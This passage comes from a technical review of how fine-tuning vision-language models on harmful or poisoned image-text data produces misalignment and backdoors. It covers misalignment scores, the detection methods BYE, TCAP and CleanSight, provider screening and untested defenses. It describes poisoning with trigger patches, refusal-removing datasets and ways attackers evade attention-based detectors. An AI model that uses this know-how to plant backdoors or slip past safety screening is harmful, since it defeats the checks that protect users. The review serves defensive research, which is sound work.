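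The starting model averaged 1.37 on the photo questions. After training at rank 8, it averaged 39.12, and the score rose with rank to 70.71 at rank 128 before leveling off at 71.38 at rank 256. On the text-only questions, the model scored 41.19 at rank 128 but only 1.19 at rank 8, so testing the rank-8 model with text alone would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

The image and text test sets contain different questions, so the gap between their scores cannot be attributed to the image alone. Every training example also included a photo, so the model may have learned to answer badly mainly when it receives one. Asking the same questions with and without an image would separate these explanations. Either way, a model tuned on images needs safety tests that include images.

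The judge scored how misaligned the answers were, so 70.71 is not an attack success rate and doesn't mean that 71% of the answers were harmful. The test doesn't measure refusals. Keeping the worst of three answers also raises the score, and the plain average at rank 128 was 55.23. The judge's instructions were to choose the higher range when in doubt and to count misdescribing the image as a possible sign of misalignment. One tuned model described a skydiving scene that wasn't in the picture and scored 95. Some of the increase may therefore reflect damaged vision, although the starting model's score of 1.37 shows that the judge didn't give every answer a high score.

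Gulati and Raval also varied the share of harmful examples in the training set, filling the rest with harmless ones. With 10% harmful examples, the score was already 39.12, more than half the score with fully harmful data. But they report the same score and the same margin (±1.51) for rank 8 with fully harmful data. The match could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely, so it would be unwise to rely much on the exact number until someone repeats the test.

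### Ten components, and two incomplete repairs

To find out how concentrated the harmful behavior was, Gulati and Raval recorded the tuned model's internal vectors at the last token of each test prompt. They then applied singular value decomposition to these vectors. If σᵢ is the strength of direction i, the share of the variation explained by the first k directions is

ρ(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

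About ten directions explained 60–70% of the variation in the language layers, and fewer than five explained most of the variation in the vision encoder. Gulati and Raval conclude that the misalignment occupies a small subspace.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the calculation used the tuned model's raw vectors instead of their difference from the starting model's. The raw vectors also encode the subject of the question, the prompt format and everything else the model represents. Gulati and Raval don't report how much of the starting model's variation ten directions explain. If that were also 65%, the result would not be evidence about harm. Without that comparison, the ten directions are not a sound basis for a projection defense.

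They first tried to repair the model by fine-tuning it again, on about 2,000 safe examples from BeaverTails-V, a multimodal safety dataset. The examples came from one narrow topic unrelated to the faces, since a real defender might not know what the harmful data had been about. The score fell from 70.71 to 40.79, which reversed only 43% of the rise even though the repair used more examples than the harmful training had.

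The second repair, activation steering, edits the model's internal vectors while it answers. Gulati and Raval ran the same prompts through both models and averaged the difference at one layer:

c = average of (tuned model's vector − starting model's vector)

They then subtracted α · c at that layer for every token the tuned model produced. With α = 1.1, the score fell to about 55 at both layer 20 and layer 25. With α = 1.7, it fell further to 50.36 at layer 20 but rose to 69.09 at layer 25, probably because the larger subtraction made the answers less coherent. Adding the vector raised the score to 79.17. The direction therefore affects the behavior, but subtracting it reversed at most 29% of the damage.

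Steering also requires the starting model, and anyone who has that can discard the harmful update and return to a score of 1.37. A repair is worthwhile only if the update also taught something useful. This dataset had no useful task, so the study can't show how much skill either repair would preserve. The study also didn't combine the repairs or test any defense during the harmful training.

### Why separate filters miss harmful pairs

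A text filter on the questions and answers and an image filter on the pictures can catch examples in which one part is harmful by itself, but they can't catch examples in which the harm comes from the combination. Li and colleagues treat this risk as its own category in their survey of multimodal safety. They add that defenders can no longer assume they know which kind of input an attacker has compromised.

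Take a version of SIUO's kite question that asks whether a place is good for flying one, with two possible pictures and two possible answers:

| Picture | "Yes, it's a good spot." | "No, it's too dangerous." |
|---|---|---|
| Open field | Correct | Wrong but harmless |
| Field under power lines | Dangerous | Correct |

The dangerous example has the same text as one correct example and the same picture as another. A text filter therefore has to keep or drop both "yes" examples, and an image filter has to keep or drop both power-line examples. Stricter thresholds don't help, because neither filter receives both the text and the picture. The judge has to receive the picture, the question and the answer together.

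Even common moderation tools don't always do this for every kind of harm. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, its model accepts both text and images but checks only text for harassment. For Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models on Azure, Microsoft applies its content filters to prompts and answers but not to images. The Azure filters are meant for a model in use, but a customer might easily reuse the same tools to screen training data and assume that they cover everything.

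Even a good joint judge misses some harmful examples. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones. Screening then removes 90 harmful examples and 198 harmless ones, leaving 10 harmful examples. That is about 0.1% of the data, the same share that made the undefended model less safe in Wang and colleagues' six-task experiment. Screening therefore leaves fewer harmful examples for the other defenses to handle, but it can't replace those defenses.

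Covertly harmful data can also pass moderation. *DPOison-VL (2026)* reports that filters based on a model's internal features did poorly at separating poisoned preference data from clean data.

### How BYE finds poisoned images

*Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Believe Your Eyes (BYE), a method that looks for poisoned examples by their effect on the model instead of their content. BYE was built only for datasets in which some images contain a small patch, and the model learns to give a fixed output whenever the patch appears.

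The method relies on attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier vector contributes to the next token. When a tuned model answers a question about a normal picture, its attention usually spreads over the relevant parts. When the picture contains the trigger, attention collapses onto the patch. BYE uses this difference as follows:

1. Fine-tune the VLM on the whole dataset, including any poison.
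2. Run the tuned model on every training example. At each layer, record the attention from the first answer token to each image vector, averaged over the layer's attention heads.
3. Compute the entropy H = −Σ aₜ log aₜ, where aₜ is the attention to image vector t. Low entropy means that attention is concentrated.
4. For each layer, fit two bell curves to the entropies of all examples. Keep the layer if |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) is at least 2, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each curve.
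5. Average each example's entropy over the kept layers, fit two bell curves again, and drop the examples in the lower group.
6. Repeat the fine-tuning on the examples that remain.

The entropy would be log 576, or about 6.4, if attention were spread evenly over all of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image vectors, and log 4, or about 1.4, if it were spread evenly over only four. Real examples are less extreme. A layer whose two groups have means of 5.0 and 3.5 and standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5 scores 2.3 in step 4, so BYE would keep it.

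The researchers poisoned 10% of each dataset by adding a small black square to the middle of the image and changing the target output to "Backdoor Attack!". They then measured how often the square produced that output. Backdoor papers usually call this the attack success rate, but the table lists it as trigger success because it doesn't measure refusals. All figures are percentages, before and after BYE.

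| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5, trigger success | LLaVA-1.5, poison found | InternVL2.5, trigger success | InternVL2.5, poison found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 97.3 → 0.1 | 94.7 | 97.1 → 9.0 | 97.9 |
| IconQA (diagrams) | 87.9 → 0.0 | 86.4 | 92.1 → 6.9 | 91.0 |
| Flickr30k | 82.8 → 1.4 | 80.3 | 76.6 → 12.4 | 82.0 |
| RSVQA (satellite images) | 99.9 → 0.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 → 7.2 | 99.8 |

Task scores stayed within three points of those from ordinary fine-tuning. Dropping a random 20% of the data barely reduced trigger success, so the gain came from choosing the right examples to drop.

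With InternVL2.5 on RSVQA, BYE missed only about 2 of 1,000 poisoned examples, yet the trigger still worked 7% of the time. With LLaVA-1.5 on Flickr30k, BYE left in nearly 200 poisoned examples, but the trigger worked only 1.4% of the time. The share of poison found is evidently a poor guide to whether the backdoor survives, so a customer should test the retrained model too.

BYE requires a second round of training, and it might also discard honest examples. A dataset can naturally contain two groups of examples, such as reading one number from an invoice and describing a whole scene. The first task might concentrate attention enough for BYE to remove its examples, so a sample of what the filter removes is worth checking.

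### Where BYE stops working

Later tests of BYE were much less favorable. *TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) poisoned 10% of ScienceQA and ran BYE on newer models. With a patch trigger, BYE still worked on InternVL2.5. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it found 99.9% of the poisoned examples, but only 14.5% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, so it flagged about 69% of the dataset (10% × 99.9 / 14.5). On LLaVA-NeXT, it found only 7.4% of the poisoned examples. Attention in newer models apparently doesn't always collapse onto a patch.

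BYE also fails when the trigger covers the whole image, because the model's attention then doesn't concentrate in one region. It found none of the poisoned examples for InternVL2.5 when a faint pattern was blended over each ScienceQA picture. In one LLaVA-NeXT run, it discarded clean examples and kept poisoned ones, and the resulting model had 0% accuracy and a 100% trigger success rate.

Liu and colleagues propose an alternative, TCAP, which measures how attention divides among the system instructions, the image and the user's text. It selects attention heads in the later layers whose share of attention to the system instructions separates the examples into groups, then combines those heads' votes. Against the blended pattern, TCAP brought the trigger's success rate to between 0% and 6.2% in 14 of 15 model-dataset combinations, and to 15.6% in the other. It also detected text triggers, though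 one based on sentence structure still worked 23.9% of the time on InternVL2.5.

*A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense (2026)* reports that older backdoor defenses did worse. On Flickr30k, the trigger succeeded 98.2% of the time with no defense and 71.3% of the time after pruning suspicious neurons, which was the best of three existing methods.

None of this addresses a dataset made to remove refusals. Such a dataset needs no trigger, so there is no patch to draw the model's attention. If every example is harmful, there is also no clean majority to compare the poisoned examples against. A clean result from BYE or TCAP is evidence against certain backdoors, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the data is harmless.

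### What providers do with uploaded images

OpenAI scans images before training and, according to its *Vision fine-tuning* guide, excludes any that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs). Microsoft has a nearly identical rule on Azure. Either rule would have excluded Gulati and Raval's face photos, but only because they show faces. The rules apply to what an image shows, not to whether it is harmful in combination with its question and answer.

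Such rules also affect honest customers. In a forum post titled *Issue with Too Many Image Skipping During Vision-Fine-Tuning*, a user reports that OpenAI skipped 1,730 of 9,443 examples, although nearly all the pictures were of plants. The stated reasons included broken links and wrong file formats, as well as the presence of people and faces. Customers should therefore check how many examples the provider used before judging the tuned model.

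Both companies test the finished model too. OpenAI checks its behavior in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a threshold, and OpenAI blocks deployment if too many answers fail. Microsoft checks the training data first and then holds simulated conversations with the tuned model before the customer can deploy it. In *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API (2024)*, OpenAI also promised to keep running safety tests and monitoring how customers use their models.

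Testing the finished model is the provider's best protection against a dataset made to remove refusals, because it works even if every training example looked innocent. It is much weaker against backdoors, since the test prompts probably won't contain the trigger. OpenAI's guide doesn't specify whether its tests of the 13 categories include images. Text-only tests could miss models like the rank-8 Gemma one, which looked almost normal on text questions.

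OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which stopped accepting new customers in May 2026. Existing customers can't start jobs after January 6, 2027. The version of GPT-4o used for vision fine-tuning shuts down on January 14, along with the models customers built on it. Microsoft plans to keep tuned versions of that model running until March 31, 2027, though it guaranteed new training only until the end of September 2026. Google offers a similar service for its Gemini models, described in Google Cloud's *Image tuning*. Customers who move to open-weight models will lose the provider's checks and have to run their own.

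### Which defenses have faced harmful image-text data

Few tests have been published, and they measure different things. In the table, "harmful" means examples meant to make the model unsafe in general, and "backdoor" means examples with a trigger.

| Defense | Share of bad data | Result | Attacker who knows the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPA | 0.1% harmful | Average ASR 7.2%, against 58.2% undefended | Not tested |
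| Harmless narrow fine-tuning | 100% harmful | Misalignment score 70.7 → 40.8 | Not tested |
| Activation steering | 100% harmful | Misalignment score 70.7 → 50.4 | Not tested |
| BYE | 10% backdoor | Trigger success 0–12.4% in its own tests | One limited test |
| TCAP | 10% backdoor | Trigger success 0–15.6% with a blended pattern | Main tests used existing attacks |

No defense for VLMs seems to have a published result on general loss of refusals when the harmful share of the data is between 0.1% and 100%, where a planted minority would usually fall. There also appears to be no test of whether VLGuard mixing, SafeLoRA, SafeGrad or merging prevents this loss on deliberately harmful image-text data. DER offers some hope because it kept ASR low in text models even when 30% of the data was harmful, but nobody has shown that this carries over to images.

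Tests against an attacker who knows the defense are even rarer. Rong and colleagues tried several triggers per image to spread out the attention that BYE measures. The triggers still worked only 1.2% of the time on ScienceQA, though BYE caught a smaller share of the poisoned examples (88.6%) and wrongly flagged more clean ones. This tests only one possible strategy, and the attacker didn't adjust the data after seeing which examples BYE caught.

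*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models (2026)* reports a stronger test. Its defense, CleanSight, detects parts of the image that receive suspicious attention and suppresses them while the model answers. The simulated attackers knew exactly how CleanSight worked and trained their backdoors to evade it. CleanSight cut the trigger success rate of attacks aimed at its detection step from 52.7–100% to at most 7.4%. The test was demanding in that these attackers could change the training loss, which a customer who only uploads data can't do. But CleanSight protects a model only if the operator runs it, and someone who holds the weights can leave it out.

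*GradSentry (2026)* tests a poison filter for text models against an attacker who knows the algorithm. There seems to be no comparable test for methods that try to preserve refusals in a fine-tuned VLM, but this precedent shows that one is feasible. A provider could give a trusted red team a full description of its defense and the same access as a customer, then let the team revise its data after each failed attempt. The provider should fix the number of attempts in advance and report the worst result at several proportions of harmful data, such as 1%, 10% and 100%, with separate ASRs for text and images. It should also run the same attacks on an undefended model, because an attack that fails on both models is not evidence that the defense works.
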